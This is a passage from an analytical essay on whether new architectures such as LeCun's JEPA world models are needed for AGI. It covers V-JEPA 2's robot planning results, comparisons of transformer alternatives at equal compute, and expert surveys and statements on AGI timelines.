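LeCun's former team has produced the best evidence against comparing children and AI models by bytes of data alone. Its video model V-JEPA 2 trained on more than a million hours of video, over sixty times what the child has seen, and the robot arm it controls still drops cups. The child must be learning more from each hour, as Chollet's definition of intelligence would suggest. *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, an overview of the alternatives by the news site Transformer, makes the same point about driving. Its writer needed 50 hours of supervised practice, while Waymo's self-driving system has covered more than 200 million miles and still makes odd mistakes. Since Waymo's system is not a language model, its need for so much data suggests that the inefficiency is common to deep learning in general, and that replacing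 language models would not necessarily fix it.

### Planning and the physical world

LeCun's remaining objection is that language models lack a world model. Brown University (2026) quotes him describing a world model as a system that takes the present state of the world and an imagined action and predicts the resulting state. A machine could use it to compare actions before choosing one. According to Tech Times, he told MIT Technology Review that language models can't predict the consequences of their actions and can't truly reason or plan.

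Results in 2026 refuted the claim in that general form. GPT-6 Astra, run with its developer's memory settings, usually needed fewer moves than the median person in the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3. On METR's tests, models complete software tasks that take people many hours. Neither result proves that the models have an internal world model, as LeCun could point out, but his claim was about what they can do.

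The claim is stronger for the physical world, because a kitchen doesn't have exact states and rules as grid games and computer programs do. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), acknowledges that current models still struggle to make robust decisions in interactive environments.

LeCun's objection is more serious for forecasts of full automation, or of world economic growth of more than 15% a year, than for AI 2027. Those forecasts require machines that can build things. AI 2027 requires systems that can write programs and do AI research, and a model could do both without being able to load a dishwasher.

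### What a JEPA predicts

LeCun proposed the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture (JEPA) in 2022 as a way to learn a world model from video. An encoder turns each observation, such as a frame of video, into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its content. A predictor then takes the embedding and an action, and estimates the embedding of the next observation. A robotics paper, *Flow Policies as Actions of Skill-Level World Models* (2026), gives the training loss for one recent version, which in slightly simplified form is

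$$\text{loss} = \left\| P\big(E(o_k),\, a_k\big) - E(o_{k+1}) \right\|^2 + \lambda R(E)$$

Here *E* is the encoder, *P* is the predictor, and *o*ₖ and *a*ₖ are the observation and action at step *k*. The first term measures how far the predicted embedding is from the embedding of the actual observation.

The encoder could make that term zero by giving every image the same embedding, but the predictions would then be useless because they would be the same for every image. Researchers call this collapse. The second term prevents it by penalising embeddings that vary too little, and λ sets the size of the penalty. V-JEPA 2 instead prevents collapse by taking its targets from a second encoder. Training does not adjust this encoder directly, and its parameters are a slowly moving average of the first encoder's.

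A JEPA predicts embeddings rather than pixels because much of what a camera records is unpredictable, such as where each leaf on a tree will be in a second. A model that has to predict every pixel uses much of its capacity on such details, and when several outcomes are possible, its safest prediction is a blurred average of them. An encoder can leave out the leaves and keep the path of a thrown ball. Text doesn't have this problem because a language model can give a probability to each token in a finite vocabulary, whereas there is no comparable list of possible next frames. But LeCun argues that words leave out most of what a child learns by looking and touching.

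To choose an action, V-JEPA 2's robot version works backwards from a picture of the goal:

1. The encoder turns the current camera image and the picture of the goal into embeddings.
2. The planner draws 800 candidate actions at random, and the predictor estimates the embedding that each would lead to.
3. The planner keeps the candidates that end closest to the goal, draws new ones near them, and goes through ten such rounds.
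4. The robot carries out the best action, takes a new picture and starts again.

The planner compares outcomes before acting, which LeCun says language models can't do. It can also plan several actions ahead, but then two familiar problems return: errors accumulate because each prediction builds on the one before, and the number of possible sequences grows exponentially with their length. The robot limits these problems by looking again after every action, much as a reasoning model checks its own work.

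### The V-JEPA 2 experiments

Assran, Bardes and colleagues, including LeCun, tested the method at Meta in *V-JEPA 2* (2025). They first trained an encoder with up to a billion parameters on more than a million hours of internet video and a million images. They trained it to predict the embeddings of hidden parts of each clip, which requires no labels and no record of anyone's actions. They then fixed the encoder's parameters and trained a predictor with 300 million parameters on less than 62 hours of video of a robot arm, including failed attempts, together with a record of the arm's movements.

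Assran and colleagues tested the system on robot arms in two laboratories that had not supplied any of the training video. They compared it with Octo, a model that learns to imitate demonstrations. Octo had trained on more than a million robot trajectories, and they trained it further on the collection from which their own 62 hours came. The table gives the average success rate over the two laboratories, with ten trials in each.

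| Task | Octo | V-JEPA 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 15% | 65% |
| Grasp a box | 0% | 25% |
| Move while holding a cup | 15% | 75% |
| Move while holding a box | 70% | 75% |
| Pick up a cup and place it | 15% | 80% |
| Pick up a box and place it | 10% | 65% |

In one of the laboratories, the researchers also tested Cosmos, an Nvidia model that predicts the future by generating video. Cosmos reached the target position in 80% of trials but never picked up an object and placed it, while V-JEPA 2 placed the cup in 80% of trials and the box in 50%. Cosmos took four minutes to choose each action, and V-JEPA 2 took 16 seconds. *From Generation to Simulation* (2026), a survey of world models, calls this a fifteenfold advantage under comparable conditions. However, V-JEPA 2 evaluated ten times as many candidate actions, so it was about 150 times as fast per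 candidate.

These results are good evidence that planning takes less computation when a model predicts embeddings than when it generates video. V-JEPA 2 did better with much less training video and far fewer parameters than Cosmos, which trained on about 20 million hours of video and has 7 billion parameters. The comparison isn't entirely fair to Cosmos, because as far as Assran and colleagues know, nobody had used it to control a robot before.

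The results provide little evidence about human-level planning. The system planned only one action ahead. For the pick-and-place tasks, Assran and colleagues divided the task into steps for it by supplying two intermediate pictures, one of the arm gripping the object and one of the object near its destination. They also tried several camera positions by hand before finding one that worked well.

V-JEPA 2 differs less from current methods than one would expect from the debate. Its encoder and predictor are both transformers, and LeCun mainly changed what they learn to predict. It also improves with scale. Average accuracy on six recognition tasks rose from 84.2% to 88.2% through a combination of eleven times as many videos, a model more than three times the size, longer training and higher resolution. On a test of predicting a cook's action one second ahead, the correct action was among the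 model's top five guesses 32.7% of the time with 300 million parameters and 38.0% with a billion. A forecast based on JEPAs would therefore also have to assume that gains from scaling will continue.

### JEPA since 2025

In December 2025 LeCun and several researchers who later joined AMI Labs published VL-JEPA, which connects the method to language. LeMagIT's *Modèles monde* reports that VL-JEPA, with 1.6 billion parameters, understands images as well as the best 2-billion-parameter models and needs 2.85 times fewer decoding operations. That reduction is useful, but LeMagIT remarks that matching models of about the same size is not impressive in itself.

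Planning has improved more slowly. *Value-guided action planning with JEPA world models* (January 2026) calls earlier results "promising yet still limited". *GURU* (2026), an engineering paper that reviews the field, cites a later study that varied the encoder, predictor, training objective and planner separately. The best combination outperformed two strong baselines on simulated and real robot data.

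*GURU* also summarises a proof that a JEPA with a certain penalty against collapse recovers the true variables that govern a system, provided the system's rules stay the same and random disturbances simply add to the outcome. A ball rolling over a slightly uneven floor might meet those conditions, but a room with people in it probably wouldn't. Tech Times reported that a benchmark paper published within days of the proof found current world models brittle. *GURU* uses a JEPA as one carefully bounded component of a larger system, which seems consistent with the evidence.

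AMI Labs' chief executive, Alexandre LeBrun, says the project starts with fundamental research and is not a typical startup that can release a product in three months, according to Financial Express' *AI godfather Yann LeCun’s AMI Labs raises $1 billion funding*.

### Other bets

Ilya Sutskever says that models generalise much worse than people do. In late 2025 he divided the history of deep learning into an age of research, from 2012 to 2020, and an age of scaling, from 2020 to 2025, and said that the field was returning to research, "just with big computers". He declined to describe his ideas for fixing the generalisation problem, so outsiders cannot test them.

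David Silver and Richard Sutton, two pioneers of reinforcement learning, argued in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) that systems which learn from human data can't go far beyond what people know, and that future agents should learn mostly from the results of their own actions. Their best evidence is AlphaZero, which surpassed people at chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself. But most work, unlike a board game, doesn't offer unlimited practice or a clear measure of success. Reasoning models already use part of this approach for mathematics and code, so the proposal is as much an extension of language models as a replacement for them.

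Continual learning would let a model keep learning after its release. At present a released model's parameters stay fixed, so it can't gain experience in a job as a new employee does. The main obstacle is that networks trained on new material tend to forget the old. Developers have partly worked around this by letting models keep notes and retrieve them. Better memory settings alone greatly raised Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3. Some of the expected benefits of continual learning may therefore not require changing the parameters, but nobody has shown that notes can replace months of experience.

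Large developers are also working on world models. Transformer notes that Google DeepMind announced plans in early 2025 for very large generative models that simulate the world, the approach LeCun rejects. If world models turn out to be necessary, the companies that now sell language models may well be the ones to build them.

### Architectures at equal compute

No one has proven that scaling is enough to reach transformative AI or that a new architecture is needed, though sceptics often treat the first claim as speculation and the second as established. Outperforming a transformer with the same data and compute is strong evidence for a new design, but few designs have done so.

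In the best-known test of this kind, Sharan Narang and colleagues at Google rebuilt dozens of published modifications of the transformer in a single codebase in 2021 and compared them at similar size and with similar amounts of computation. Most did not meaningfully improve performance. Most of those that helped were minor changes or had been developed in the same codebase, which suggests that many published gains had depended on the details of one laboratory's setup.

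A newer comparison was more favorable to alternative architectures. In 2024 Roger Waleffe and colleagues at Nvidia trained models with 8 billion parameters on the same data, up to 3.5 trillion tokens. A transformer uses attention to compare each token with all the earlier ones, while Mamba, the alternative, keeps a running summary of fixed size. Pure Mamba models trailed the transformer on tasks that required copying from earlier text. But a hybrid with a few attention layers beat the transformer by 2.65 points on average over 12 benchmarks, and the researchers expected it to generate text up to eight times as fast as the transformer. Forecasters already include improvements of this kind in algorithmic progress, and the hybrid design did not give the model a new kind of ability.

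JEPA has not passed such a test. Assran and colleagues evaluated several video and image encoders in the same way, but the encoders were trained on different data, and the researchers warn that the results compare whole systems rather than methods. They have not published an experiment that trains a JEPA and a language model on the same video and text with the same compute and then tests both on the same planning problems.

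A small experiment could also mislead, since the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with compute. LeCun's supporters at AMI Labs can afford an experiment large enough to test his theory seriously. At Cotra's revised price for 2025, a tenth of the company's $1.03 billion would buy about 4 × 10²⁶ operations, twice the estimate for training GPT-4.5.

### What researchers and executives expect

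Surveys show that LeCun's doubts are common. For a report published in March 2025, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) asked how likely it was that "scaling up current AI approaches" would yield AGI, and 76% of respondents answered "unlikely" or "very unlikely". The survey's 475 respondents, about two thirds of them academics, had chosen to take part.

The question's wording makes the result hard to use against forecasts. Respondents could reasonably have counted reasoning models as either a current approach or a new one, since o1 was only a few months old when the report appeared. The question was also about scaling alone, which hardly any well-known forecasts rely on. Aschenbrenner, for example, expected half of the growth in effective compute to come from better algorithms, so a respondent could have answered "very unlikely" and still agreed with his date.

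In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of experts when AGI would arrive. Their median probability that it would exist before 2100 was 80%. Assuming it would, their median date was 2050, and the superforecasters' was 2047. The institute set a high bar for AGI, defining it as a system better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. It also noted that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is underestimating progress. The answers show that many informed people expect a long wait, but not whether they think AGI will require a new architecture.

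In *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling*, from early 2026, Gary Marcus quotes Altman, the head of OpenAI, as betting that there is a new architecture to be found that would improve on transformers as much as transformers improved on LSTMs. Marcus contrasts this with Altman's statement fourteen months earlier that OpenAI knew how to build AGI, and concludes that insiders are losing faith in pure scaling.

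Altman's remark doesn't support the headline. He was saying where he would look for a breakthrough, with AI's help, and in the passage Marcus quotes he did not say that AGI requires one. The two statements are compatible, because a better method can exist even if the present one would be enough. If he is right, AGI would come sooner than forecast, which is the opposite of what Marcus suggests. At Aschenbrenner's rate of progress, another 352-fold gain, the size that Gundlach and colleagues estimated for the transformer, would bring his forecast date for AGI forward by two and a half years.

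Genewein and colleagues take the need for new ideas more seriously. They report a relatively broad consensus that today's recipe of pre-training, further training, reasoning and tools is not enough for human-level AGI. They distinguish evolutions of this recipe, such as continual learning and better memory, from paradigm shifts, such as an entirely new architecture. They think AGI will need some of the evolutions, which large research communities are already working on. They consider paradigm shifts "near impossible" to predict, and expect one mainly if the present approach reaches its limits.

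They also argue that AI could have large economic effects without further breakthroughs. If the compute cost of a fixed AI workload falls by a factor of four every year, a job that costs $1 billion today will cost about $250,000 in six years. That would make existing abilities available almost everywhere, although it would not add the ones LeCun says are missing.

The belief that AGI needs an unknown architecture limits sceptics as much as forecasters, because it leaves them no trend to extrapolate and no grounds for a precise date, early or late. The transformer did not arrive on a schedule, and its successor could come next year or in thirty years. Sceptics who conclude that AGI must be decades away because it needs a breakthrough are forecasting when an invention will happen, with less data than there is for the scaling laws.
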